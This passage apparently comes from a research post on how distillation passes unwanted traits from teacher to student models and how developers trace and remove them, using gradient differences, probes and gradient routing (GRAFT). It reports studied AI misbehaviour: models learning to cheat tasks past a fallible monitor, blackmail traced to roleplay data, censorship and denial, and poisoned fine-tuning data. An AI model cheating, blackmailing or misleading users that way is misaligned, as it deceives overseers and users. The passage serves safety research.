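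CTGT's other main finding makes its null result less informative. A second copy of GPT-OSS, trained on its own corrected work, did as well at financial reasoning as the copy trained on DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek's answers taught the student nothing it couldn't learn from itself, the experiment is a weak test of whether a student acquires a teacher's unwanted traits along with its skills.

So the two studies probably don't contradict each other. CTGT's result is somewhat reassuring about training a large, finished assistant on a censored model's answers in one technical field, but it is little evidence about training a base model on such a model's answers on all topics.

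Censorship also seems to be a habit that leaves a model's knowledge intact. *Censored LLMs as a natural testbed for secret knowledge* reports that simple prompting methods made three heavily censored Chinese models much more truthful. A student can pick up such a habit without losing any knowledge, and a small amount of training can apparently reverse it. Conmy wrote 660 questions about China and added them to the training data. The student's rate of denial rose to 48% when Qwen answered them and fell to about 5% when the more honest Gemma 3 27B did.

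### Finding the responsible data

A developer who wants to replace the right answers first has to find them. Methods for tracing a behavior to training data usually estimate the effect of removing a few examples. But removing a few may change nothing even when the data as a whole produces the trait, as with single artworks in Dai and Gifford's image generators. Engels and Nanda's method can replace the answers in any share of the data while keeping the prompts the same. However, testing each guess about the source takes another training run, and someone has to think of the guess first, which is harder when the source is as unexpected as roleplay is for blackmail.

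Comparing gradients reduces the need to guess. The gradient $g_i$ of a training example shows how learning from it would change each of the model's weights. Suppose a developer has answers to the same $n$ prompts from a suspect teacher and from a clean one. The average difference is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g_i^{\text{suspect}} - g_i^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

Much of what the two sets share, such as topics and format, cancels out, leaving the direction in which the suspect teacher pushes the student. The examples whose gradients point most strongly in that direction are the most likely to carry the trait. Rosser and colleagues developed a method of this kind, GradDiff, and tested it on datasets from teachers with a planted trait and from a clean teacher. It could identify the planted trait without being given a description of it.

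A developer can also use clean twins of the suspect documents to test removal, by replacing the flagged documents with their twins, retraining the student and checking whether the trait has weakened. But few developers have a clean twin of their teacher. The rest would have to use a different model, as Engels and Nanda did with OLMo's answers, and that model may have unwanted traits of its own.

A cheaper method uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* applied one to OLMo 2 7B, which began complying during a late stage of training with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. The probe identified the training examples responsible, and retraining without them reduced the behavior by 63% without harming general performance. Gradient-based methods and judge models did less well and cost about ten times as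 much, excluding the cost of building the probe. Filtering can therefore reduce a trait that nobody designed if the filter can recognize the examples that cause it, although in this case more than a third of the behavior remained.

Auditing a dataset in isolation can also miss effects that appear only when a developer mixes it with other data, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*.

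Another approach is designed to work even when the filter misses things. In Cloud (2026), *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, a monitor flags suspicious examples but makes systematic mistakes, and filtering out what it flags doesn't stop the model from learning to cheat on its tasks. The paper's method, GRAFT, keeps the flagged examples in the training data but lets them change only a separate set of added weights, which the developer deletes afterward. In one test of GRAFT, Qwen3-32B learned from the work of a stronger model that sometimes cheated but did not learn to cheat.

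This may work better than filtering because the added weights are active during training. Once they produce the cheating, the main weights have less to learn from examples of cheating that the monitor missed. Filtering would delete only the flagged examples, so the main weights would still learn the behavior from the missed ones.

### Where the teacher got the trait

Developers often finish training a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of giving the model answers to imitate. Removing documents from the corpus would not necessarily prevent a trait that comes from these rewards.

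For Gemini, the evidence suggests that safety-related traits come from the training data. In an earlier post, the same Google DeepMind team took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned them on Gemini's example answers, with no reinforcement learning. On most tests of safety-related behavior, these models scored about the same as the released ones. The team doesn't extend this finding to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. The finding also doesn't fully settle where the traits began. A teacher model wrote example answers for Gemini's fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may have shaped that teacher, so traits it learned from rewards could have reached Gemini through those answers.

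In Koghuashvili's comparison, both teachers began as the same Qwen model and only one went through the additional training, so the preference for gambles came from that training and not from Qwen's original corpus. The behavior in Goodfire's experiment can also be traced to a stage of training, since OLMo 2 refused the harmful requests until its late training, and removing data from that stage reduced the problem. But the experiment covered only one model and did not include a student model.

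Conmy and CTGT used finished models as teachers, so their experiments can't show how the teachers acquired their traits. Conmy found that Qwen3.5's base model was already censored to some extent, but this censorship may not have come from web text. The base model identifies itself as Qwen unusually often, and Conmy suspects that its earlier training included assistant conversations.

To show that a student inherited an unintended trait from its teacher's training data, researchers would have to retrain the teacher without the suspect data and distill a new student from it. Dubiński and colleagues could make nearly that comparison for letter counting because they had added the skill themselves. None of the experiments on Gemini's traits, motivated reasoning or censorship included such a comparison.
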